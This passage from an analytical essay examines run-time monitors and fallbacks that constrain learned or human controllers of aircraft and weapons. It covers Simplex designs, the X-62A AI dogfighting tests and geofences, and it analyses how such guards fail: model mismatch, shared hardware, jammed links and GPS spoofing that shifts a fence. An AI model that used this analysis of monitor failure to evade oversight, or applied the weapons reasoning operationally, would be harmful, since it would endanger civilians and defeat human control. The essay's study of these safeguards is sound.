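The inequality above defines a safe set explicitly. Engineers derive it before the flight, so the monitor only has to evaluate it during the flight. For an aircraft with many more variables, flying among mountains and other traffic, engineers may be unable to find such a formula. The formulas they do find often exclude many safe states.

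The alternative is to define the safe set implicitly. The monitor simulates the fallback from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the system can remain, such as a standstill or a holding circle, the monitor allows the action. A few seconds of simulation replace the formula, and engineers can add new obstacles without redoing the mathematics. But Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it runs.

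*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such simulations to avoid having to verify the fallback in advance. At each step, the controller proposes one command, and a fallback planner adds the commands that would follow it. A decision module simulates the whole series and accepts it only if no state along the way breaks a limit and the system could safely repeat the last command forever. If the series passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or if the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last series that passed.

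The system therefore always has a checked plan available, even if both the controller and the fallback planner are wrong. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new plan would also meet that condition, so they add a second theorem about usefulness. It shows that the controller keeps control throughout if it issues only commands from which recovery is possible and the planner and the module never miss a safe plan.

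Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated groups of F-16s that start around a circle and all fly towards the opposite side. The fallback planner used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, those networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, under the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed a sort of roundabout that nobody had programmed.

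The half-foot margin was enough because the simulator and the decision module used the same model of the aircraft, but a position error of one foot in a real aircraft could have broken the limit. The main protection was the choice to set the limit at three times the near-collision distance. The method can allow for uncertainty by checking every position the system might reach. This took about two milliseconds for seven simple robots, but the calculation is much harder for aircraft, which have far more complicated dynamics.

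### What the guarantee covers

All these designs give the same kind of guarantee. Suppose a system starts in its safe set and four things are true:

- the model of its dynamics predicts the next state to within the error that the designers allowed for;
- the sensors report the current state to within their stated accuracy;
- the monitor and the fallback run on time, and the controller cannot interfere with them;
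- the fallback performs as the designers assumed.

Then the system stays within its limits whatever commands the controller proposes.

The last clause covers a neural network that nobody understands, a pilot who has passed out and a saboteur at the controls. Few results about learned systems hold so generally. This generality also lets engineers retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, which is a large practical advantage.

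But the guarantee covers only what the controller does through its commands. The theorem assumes that the controller does not crash the computer it shares with the monitor or change the sensor data. Mehmood and colleagues suggest separate hardware for this reason.

The assumptions are also never certain. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the controller. The proof treats a controller that rarely needs the monitor the same as one that often does, but their risks differ. Suppose the monitor fails once in every thousand times it is needed. The expected failure rate is then about one in a thousand years if the controller needs it once a year, and one every ten days if the controller needs it a hundred times a day.

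### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft rolled into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time for the student to recover, a system called Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system to F-16s in the autumn of 2014.

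Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with an implicit safe set, and the pilot is its unverified controller. It continually predicts the path the F-16 would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

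The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that pilots would have switched off a system that kept taking the controls. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count an activation as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. The system does not intervene during landings or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can turn it off or choose a smaller buffer for low flying.

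This is run-time assurance's strongest operational record. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the system has saved a number of lives but gives no figure. The officers interviewed for the article included Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School.

Ground collision avoidance is also a favourable case for run-time assurance, because the ground doesn't move or hide, the pilot nearly always tries to avoid it as well, and the system seldom has to act. The pilot who picks a thinner buffer will also die if it proves too thin. With a weapon, the crew would gain from a thin buffer around the target, while the people near the target would bear most of the risk.

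### Learned agents on the X-62A

The Air Force ran a harder test by putting a learned controller in the pilot's place in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights with AI agents in the first half of December 2022. Some agents fought simulated opponents at long range, and others practised dogfighting. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the dogfighting project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

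The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers retraining the AI daily and reprogramming the aircraft overnight. Conventional verification of a neural network could not keep up with that pace.

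The teams could work so fast because of the aircraft's safety trips, which they left unchanged. The Air Current reported that the trips date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that no test had carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

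Around the time of the first flights, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a similar test in which a learned controller would fly in formation with a human pilot. In its design, a filter around the neural network prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. The trips surround both the network and the filter, and confine the aircraft to a smaller range of manoeuvres than an F-16 can perform, so that the safety pilot has room to recover it. The plan also specifies daylight, clear weather and no other traffic nearby. Much of the test's safety depends on these conditions, which an enemy would not provide.

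Kohler writes that test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the X-62A dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI. But a trip disconnects the AI automatically, so both statements could be true even if the trips had fired on every flight. Neither account gives the number of trips, which would show whether the agents had learned to stay well inside the limits or often depended on the old system to keep the aircraft safe. Gray described a trip as "disconcerting" because things seem to keep getting worse before they get better, but this memory may come from other tests, since the school had flown with trips for more than two decades.

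The agents had learned by flying billions of simulated engagements, at first without any rule against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hefron told Airforce Technology that in the air the team found no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Such differences are normal in flight testing, but a monitor that relies on simulation still needs a model at least as good as the one its limits assume.

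The trips protected the aircraft and did not govern the choice of targets. DARPA (2023) described the weapons as simulated. The Defense Department had rules for using them, and said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that the team trained and tested the agents' compliance with "weapons engagement zones, and clear avenues of fire". But training and testing an agent on a rule does not provide the kind of guarantee that Simplex does. An agent could have fired a simulated missile at the wrong aircraft without coming near a structural limit.

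Tests on the aircraft have continued. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that students at the Test Pilot School had flown Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points. Engineers corrected the code and had it back on the aircraft within hours.

### A filter against a determined pilot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer kind of layer on the same jet, in September 2024. Their software, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching from one to the other:

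command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command.

The system sets the blending weight *λ* by simulating the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, and finding the smallest margin the turn would leave. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin falls to zero, *λ* rises to one and the fallback takes over. Blending needs much less computation than an optimizing filter but, unlike that filter, doesn't find the smallest possible change to a command.

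The team flew 14 test points in five flights, and the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across a geofence, but Guardrails kept it flying alongside the fence. In the final test, the pilot tried to break several limits over ten minutes without crossing the fence or the floor.

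The g-force limit held less well. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the jet exceeded that by fractions of a g because the software modelled its response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. This is a mild example of the error that results when the model in a proof differs from the real machine. Singletary and colleagues say a small extra margin or a better model would fix it.

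The other flaws were trade-offs. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as *λ* rose and fell. Guardrails also began to act higher above the floor than necessary. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but preferred to leave the pilot some control at the limit.

All these flights had a human pilot, although the software is also meant for AI controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes earlier work on such filters for fixed-wing aircraft as theory and simulation. For example, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter around a neural-network controller on a simulated X-62A, using a model built from flight data. A test pilot deliberately trying to break the limits provides a demanding test, but five flights cover far fewer situations than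 a learned controller would meet in service.

### Certifying the guard instead of the controller

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that showing this for an autonomous controller by conventional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. With run-time assurance, engineers can avoid this by verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a high standard and holding the controller to a lower one. Airliners already use a similar arrangement. Sha points out that an autopilot certified at the highest level for flight software takes its steering commands from a guidance system certified two levels lower.

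The standards body ASTM International turned this approach into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The original edition follows the Simplex architecture, and a later one also allows filters. The standard also covers aircraft with several fallbacks, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

Fallbacks can conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit a hillside and cross a geofence at the same moment. One research design handles the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial that such an aircraft could avoid the hillside but cross the fence. A single system that considers both limits together might find a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. The ranking hardly matters for a survey drone, but for an armed drone near a border it is a political decision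 about whether to lose the aircraft or enter another country's airspace.

The Pentagon's handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, is also about whether an aircraft can fly safely. A drone could meet those criteria, carry a perfectly verified monitor and still fire its missile at the wrong building.

The mathematics would work equally well for rules about targets if the relevant facts could be measured and predicted as they can in flight. Instruments measure an aircraft's height, speed and acceleration, and physics predicts how these will change over the next few seconds. No comparable equation shows whether a truck is carrying ammunition or furniture, or whether the man beside it is about to surrender. It is also harder for a filter to replace a prohibited strike with a similar permitted action. An aircraft limited to a bank of 59 degrees instead of 60 still does nearly what the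 controller intended. If a filter blocks a strike on one truck, the closest alternative may be the next truck along the road, but its proximity does not make it a lawful target.

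## Whether a weapon always has a safe fallback

Black-Box Simplex always keeps a checked plan in reserve, and Mehmood and colleagues give three examples of how such a plan can end. A car pulls over and stops, a drone lands at the nearest emergency site, and a swarm of aircraft flies in separate circles until a person can step in. Premise 3 of the argument for constraint layers requires a weapon to have an equivalent.

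Not firing works well as a fallback for a gun pointing at a parked truck. It is no longer an option once the munition has left the launcher, and it can be the most dangerous choice when people depend on the weapon for protection.

### Hold fire, abort, loiter or self-destruct

Holding fire is possible until launch, and it is safe if the delay harms nothing that the rules protect. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about lifts. A lift can reopen its doors at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because an unnecessary stop does little harm and people can nearly always take the stairs. An army that wrongly spares a parked truck may lose an opportunity, but it breaks no limit and can often attack later.

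After launch, the weapon can abort only while it still has time to steer away and somewhere harmless to go. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target and explode. Manufacturers say most loitering munitions let an operator watch over a two-way radio link and call off the attack. The operator of Israel's Harop can abort and then attack again with the same munition. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), the American Switchblade 600 circles several times for confirmation before it attacks, and the operator can call it off if noncombatants appear near the target. These descriptions come from the manufacturers, so they show that the function exists but not how often it works in combat.

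Loitering gives a munition more time, but not much. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, lists an endurance of over 50 minutes and a loitering speed of 113 kilometres per hour. If the limit is 50 minutes, a munition flying 60 kilometres at that speed arrives after 32 minutes and can circle for another 18. Flying home would take another 32 minutes, and somebody would have to be willing to recover it with a live warhead. To be able to return, it would have to turn back by about 47 kilometres out. Beyond that point, loitering only delays the choice of where the munition comes down.

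Self-destruction could settle that choice. It is safe if it works reliably and the debris lands where it won't hurt anyone, which is easy to ensure over the sea but very hard over a city. The original Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, reportedly weighs 130 kilograms, so its wreckage could kill people even if the warhead did not explode.

The munition also needs an accurate position. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This is reasonable because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. A munition that has lost both its navigation and contact with its operator still has to do something, and it cannot check what is below it.

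### The last four seconds

Suppose a missile dives at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and can pull out with a sideways acceleration *a*. The geometry is the same as for the aircraft's turn at a boundary, so to miss the ground the missile must start to pull out at least

*T* = (*v*/*a*) tan(*θ*/2)

seconds before impact. At 280 metres per second, 60 degrees and 40 m/s², *T* is about 4 seconds. Assume that the target stands in a town and that the missile cannot destroy or disarm itself.

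Suppose a woman walks out of a doorway beside the target three seconds before impact. The monitor may detect her at once, but no permitted action remains, because the missile will kill her if it continues and will hit the ground among houses about 300 metres further on if it pulls up. A second earlier, the missile was breaking no limit, but whether it was in the safe set depended on the woman, who was still behind the door.

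The last decision that can protect anyone therefore comes 4 seconds before impact, and it must rely on a forecast of who may enter the area. Mehmood and colleagues require a plan to be safe for every disturbance in the model. If the disturbances include people who can run at 5 metres per second, and the warhead is dangerous within 10 metres, the monitor must confirm that everything within 10 + 5 × 4 = 30 metres is empty, with no doors or blind spots. For cars at 15 metres per second, the radius is 70 metres. A monitor could confirm this in a desert, but it would refuse every attack on a busy street.

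The alternative is to accept some risk that people will enter the danger area in the last *T* seconds. If they enter at random, at an average rate *λ*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − e^(−*λT*). For *T* = 4 seconds, that is 0.7% if somebody comes by every ten minutes on average and 6.4% if somebody comes by every minute. The rate is an estimate, and the fighting may change it. For example, rescuers may be running towards the same street if another missile has just hit it.

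Designers can handle this uncertainty as the proportionality rule does, by limiting expected harm. The monitor can enforce such a limit using the forecast made at the 4-second mark, because the missile can still pull out then. It cannot guarantee a limit such as "no civilian within ten metres at impact". Premise 3 can therefore hold for this missile if the limits apply to decisions instead of outcomes, but the safety of people near the target then depends on how accurate the forecast is.

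### When holding fire breaks a limit

The port battery's monitor blocks any interception that would drop wreckage on more than ten people. Suppose the commander adds a second limit, that no missile may reach the ferry terminal, where 300 people are waiting. An enemy missile approaches from the sea at 250 metres per second, and the last 4 kilometres of its path cross a crowded district. The interceptors start from the terminal and average 500 metres per second.

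To hit the missile over the sea, an interceptor must fly at least 4 kilometres, which takes 8 seconds. The missile covers 2 kilometres in that time, so the battery has to launch while the missile is at least 6 kilometres away, 24 seconds before it would strike. If the radar first detects the missile at 5 kilometres, any interception will drop wreckage on the district, and holding fire will let the missile through. No action then satisfies both limits, even if the monitor is perfectly accurate and the software has no bugs.

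The conflict arises because the second limit is an obligation to engage, which rules out holding fire. A permission to engage would allow the weapon either to fire or to hold fire. Before launch, a weapon under only prohibitions and permissions can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Arkin's governor avoids the conflict because its obligations are only an extra condition for firing and never force a shot.

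The laws of war seldom require anyone to attack, so permission is enough for most offensive weapons. But defence can be obligatory. The American standing rules of engagement, for example, give unit commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units.

A designer could remove the second limit and make protecting the terminal part of the planner's objective. Holding fire would be permitted again and Premise 3 would formally hold, but 300 people could die without the constraint layer recording a violation. Ranking the limits also gives bad results in some cases. If defence always comes first, the battery may drop wreckage on hundreds of people to save a terminal that everyone has already left. If the wreckage limit comes first, it may let a missile hit 300 people to spare eleven. Comparing the expected harms would work better, but it would require the monitor to make a judgement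 much like a proportionality assessment.

The people supervising the battery may not have time to resolve the conflict either. The Department of Defense exempts defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review, and these attacks leave operators the least time to think. If a dozen missiles arrive together, an operator with 24 seconds has two seconds for each.

### Losing the link

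For many loitering munitions, the main fallback is the operator, who needs a radio link. Jamming that link can leave the operator unable to see the video feed, approve the strike or abort it.

Some weapons continue an attack after losing the connection to their operator. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that an operator had selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths without a signal and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, by contrast, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

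Armies have a reason to want drones that continue an attack after losing their link. If every drone aborted, the enemy could stop them all with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights, and drones hit their targets 70% of the time with a link and 50% without one. The army gets 28 hits if drones abort when they lose the link, and 58 if they continue. But if a civilian comes too close in 5% of attacks, then in about three of the 60 attacks without a link, the operator would have wanted to abort and couldn't.

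The 2023 American directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure but has no specific rule for a lost link. Its general requirement to end an engagement or consult the operator does not apply to a weapon that can still finish the attack as intended.

### What better fallbacks cost

Engineers can reduce these problems considerably, usually by giving up some military effect. One improvement is to have an onboard monitor make the abort decision. A Switchblade diving at 60 degrees at its listed sprint speed of 185 kilometres per hour would need about 1.5 seconds to pull out, assuming a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s². This fits the claim in Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". If an operator takes another 2.5 seconds to notice a civilian, decide and send the command, the civilian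 must be visible at least 4 seconds before impact. An onboard monitor that reacts in 0.2 seconds would reduce this to 1.7 seconds.

The monitor could therefore save someone who appeared at 3 seconds, when the operator could not, and it would still work if the link were jammed. This is a strong argument for constraint layers. However, the monitor would have to recognise a civilian through the camera of a diving weapon in a fraction of a second, and each false alarm would waste or delay an attack.

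A military could also require a short abort window in the design. By the formula above, halving a missile's speed halves the time it needs to pull out, provided it can still turn as hard. But the enemy then has twice as long to shoot it down, and a moving target has longer to get away. A stronger airframe allows harder turns but leaves less weight for fuel or explosives.

The requirement would also have to cover the operator's workload. Bode and Watts cite a claim by the maker of the Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, that one operator can control up to ten at once in a coordinated attack. Nobody can watch ten video feeds properly in the last few seconds of a dive. Letting only one munition dive at a time would give the operator a real chance to abort, but would lose much of the advantage of attacking with ten.

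Switching earlier also helps. A monitor could abort if it saw anyone, even on foot, within 70 metres of the target instead of 30. The larger circle has more than five times the area, so the monitor would abort many more attacks. For the port battery, acting earlier means firing earlier, while the missile is still over the sea, which leaves less time to find out whether the radar track is an airliner.

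The last option is to rank several fallbacks by preference. Hobbs and colleagues describe an air-collision system that considers nine manoeuvres, and note that a popular approach is to wait until just before it would be too late for the last available manoeuvre. A missile could pull out until 4 seconds before impact. After that, it could steer for the emptiest ground within reach, and if neither would work, it could disarm its warhead. A disarmed 100-kilogram missile at 280 metres per second still carries about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but it would usually kill fewer people than one with a live warhead.

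A missile that disarms itself leaves behind explosives that the enemy could salvage or a child could find. If it disarms whenever its camera detects a civilian beside the target, the enemy can also protect every launcher by putting a shop mannequin next to it.

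## Geofences and time limits

A weapon is less likely to be left without a safe option where there are few people it could harm, so a commander can confine it in advance to a place and period in which civilians are unlikely to be present. Software can enforce these limits without recognising anyone, because it needs only the weapon's location and the time.

### Boundaries in space and time

A stay-in fence marks a region the weapon must not leave, and a stay-out fence marks one it must not enter, such as a neutral country's airspace or the surroundings of a hospital. A fire-only fence lets the weapon travel elsewhere but restricts its attacks to a marked zone, like the kill zones in Arkin's simulations. The planner guarding the port might work under all three, with scout drones that stay within 60 kilometres of the harbour, keep out of the neighbouring country and attack only over the sea.

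Let *p* be the weapon's position, *q* the point where its munition will land, and *r* the distance at which the blast can still injure someone. The limits are then:

- stay in: *p* lies inside region *A*;
- stay out: *p* lies outside every forbidden region *Bⱼ*;
- fire only here: the whole circle of radius *r* around *q* lies inside zone *F*.

The fire-only limit uses *q* because a missile launched from inside a zone can land outside it.

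A commander can also set a time limit after which the weapon switches off, a period in which it must not attack, such as a ceasefire, or a window outside which it may fly but not fire. These limits again apply to when the munition lands. If a ceasefire begins at 18:00, a missile that takes five minutes to arrive must be launched before 17:55. A munition still circling at 17:59 needs a fallback.

Time limits are easier to enforce than geofences. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day, and an enemy cannot jam it. But the designer has to prevent the weapon's satellite receiver from resetting the clock, because a false signal could turn it back and extend the attack.

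### How software enforces a fence

NASA's Langley Research Center has published some of the most careful work on geofences, all of it for civilian drones. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues divide geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify violations before they happen, and act to avoid them. Their example of failure is an unmanned aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and ended up near Bergen Peak in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres to the north.

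Many commercial drones run their geofence on the same processor as the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. The same NASA group built a separate box called Safeguard. Young, Dill and colleagues describe it as a Simplex architecture in *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*. Before the flight, the operator loads the boundaries as polygons. During the flight, Safeguard estimates the drone's position and uses two methods to check whether it is inside each polygon. One method draws an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counts how often the line crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The group verified these algorithms with formal proofs, which revealed awkward shapes that ordinary testing might have missed.

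Safeguard has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Let *ε* be the furthest the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. Safeguard ends the flight when the drone comes within *ε* of the boundary, and sends the autopilot a warning earlier, at a distance of *ρε*, where *ρ* is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. If the drone simply falls from height *h* while moving at speed *v*, and air resistance is small,

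*ε* = *v*√(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 30 metres up, the fall takes about 2.5 seconds, so a drone flying at 8 metres per second needs 20 metres and one flying at 2 metres per second needs 5. A loitering munition at 185 kilometres per hour and a height of 500 metres would need about 500 metres. It would do better to turn away under power, which takes the distance worked out earlier for an aircraft at a boundary. In either case, the designer has to add the largest likely error in the position estimate.

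Young and colleagues tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone flying along a street at Langley, 30 metres up and at 8 metres per second, with a stay-out zone over the intersection ahead. When Safeguard gave its warning, the autopilot stopped the drone and backed it away. The drone made two more approaches at lower speeds, and each time it got closer before the warning came. In another flight, the team made the autopilot ignore the warning, to simulate a runaway drone. Safeguard forced a landing, and the drone never entered the zone. In a separate series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded its output, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections.

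These are good results for a small drone flying slowly over a friendly campus. The group had not yet decided how much margin to add for wind, which can carry a falling drone over the boundary. It also treated the boundary data as a safety risk, and borrowed rules from commercial aviation for checking the data and recording every change. The software enforces whatever boundary it is given, so an error of 0.01 degrees in a latitude moves a corner of the fence by 1.1 kilometres.

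The fence holds regardless of what the controller commands, provided the stored boundary is right, the position error stays within its margin, and the action at the edge works. For a fire-only zone, the weapon then harms nobody outside *F*.

### The people inside the fence

A geofence does not ensure the safety of civilians inside it. For example, two fire-only zones might each be 2 kilometres long, 500 metres wide and open for six hours. One covers a trench line held by 200 soldiers, where a single farmer has refused to leave. The other covers part of a town with 40 soldiers and 3,000 civilians. In both, the weapon attacks anyone its software classifies as a soldier. The software in this example recognises 95% of soldiers and mistakes 2% of civilians for soldiers.

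| | Trench line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers present | 200 | 40 |
| Civilians present | 1 | 3,000 |
| Soldiers classified as targets | 190 | 38 |
| Civilians classified as targets (on average) | 0.02 | 60 |
| Civilians as a share of all targets | 0.01% | 61% |

The two weapons have the same software, time limit and size of area, and neither would ever leave its geofence. In the trench, even if the weapon attacked everyone it saw, only one in 201 of its targets would be a civilian. In the town, a fairly accurate classifier still selects more civilians than soldiers. The protection comes from what the commander knew about the place when drawing the boundary, and the geofence only keeps the weapon where that knowledge applies.

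Defenders of constraint layers are right to value geofences, because a tight fence around a well-watched trench can make a mediocre classifier acceptable. But the fence cannot protect a soldier in that trench who is surrendering or badly wounded, because that soldier is also inside the zone.

The commander's knowledge also goes out of date, which is the main reason to combine a fence with a time limit. Suppose civilians wander into the trench zone at random, on average once every 100 hours. By the formula used earlier for people walking up to a target, the chance that at least one arrives is about 6% in six hours and over 99.9% in thirty days. Unless somebody keeps checking the area, a fence that was nearly as good as a list of combatants on the first morning no longer is by the end of a month-long authorization.

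### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test in which the choice of area was almost the only limit on what the drones attacked. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 in a setting called Terminator mode. They had no video feed or other link to an operator, and attacked whatever their software found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". People later flew piloted drones over the site and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

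If this is accurate, the test may be the first known case of fully autonomous drones killing people in combat. But the evidence comes from one man in the industry, and without a video feed there is little to check his account against. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) dates the test to around the middle of 2024 and reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't, since Ukraine officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack. Some later writers have gone further than the evidence allows, including Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who states as fact in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the swarm killed at least two combatants.

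Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test. The ten drones are known to have hit only two soldiers and a truck, and it is unclear what several of them hit, if anything. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the result as a sign that attacks work better with people involved.

None of these accounts describes a mechanism that kept the drones inside the area. They may have had a geofence, or the operators may have pointed them at a stretch of front and relied on their short range. In either case, the safety of a civilian or a wounded soldier in the area would have depended entirely on not being seen. A front line after months of fighting is probably about as close to the empty trench as a real place gets, so the choice of area may well have been enough to spare civilians, but nobody can confirm this because there is no recording of what the drones attacked.

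### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Andrew Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports how Ukrainian officers and drone experts think the attack worked. Operators programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to that station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise, but it hit a wall on the way in.

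The case for autonomy is stronger here than at Bakhmut, though it also relies on evidence from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, and say that an unencrypted one held images of the terrain and code for the types of target to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the photographed modules came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider also reports on computers found in other Russian drones.

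A geofence would probably have made no difference. The drone went where its operators had chosen and exploded a short distance from its target, so any fence wide enough to allow the attack would probably have included the wall. A stricter design could have kept the warhead unarmed until the drone had a clear path to the tanks, but that would restrict the attack rather than the area.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They did not select the three people who died, but they had selected a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at recruitment centres. If the officials are right, the worst decision in the attack was where to strike, and a geofence would have kept the drone within the area the operators had chosen.

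### How false signals move the fence

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, such as those of the American GPS. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out with noise (jamming) or imitate them with slightly altered ones (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, while a spoofed one keeps reporting a wrong position.

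Suppose spoofing shifts the position estimate by *δ*, so that the monitor uses *p̂* = *p* + *δ* instead of the true position *p*. The monitor allows the weapon to be wherever *p̂* lies inside the permitted area *A*, so the weapon's true position can be anywhere in *A* shifted by −*δ*. The fence keeps its size and shape but moves as far as the estimate does, in the opposite direction.

For example, a fire-only zone might cover a trench line 2 kilometres west of a village. An enemy transmitter makes every receiver in the district report a position 2 kilometres too far west. When the weapon is over the village, its monitor calculates that it is over the trenches and permits it to fire. The monitor also enforces the village hospital's stay-out zone over a field instead of the hospital, and it records no violation. The enemy may not have intended this or even known that the weapon had a geofence,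 since shifting every receiver's position is a common way to throw drones off course.

Drones have repeatedly strayed across borders in this war, so the danger is a practical one. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine cases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2025 and at least 15 more by 21 May 2026. Incidents increased further as Ukraine attacked Russian ports on the Baltic. On 1 September, one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva before turning back, and about half an hour later another crossed into southeastern Estonia (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and people in all three countries received alerts to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight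 drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

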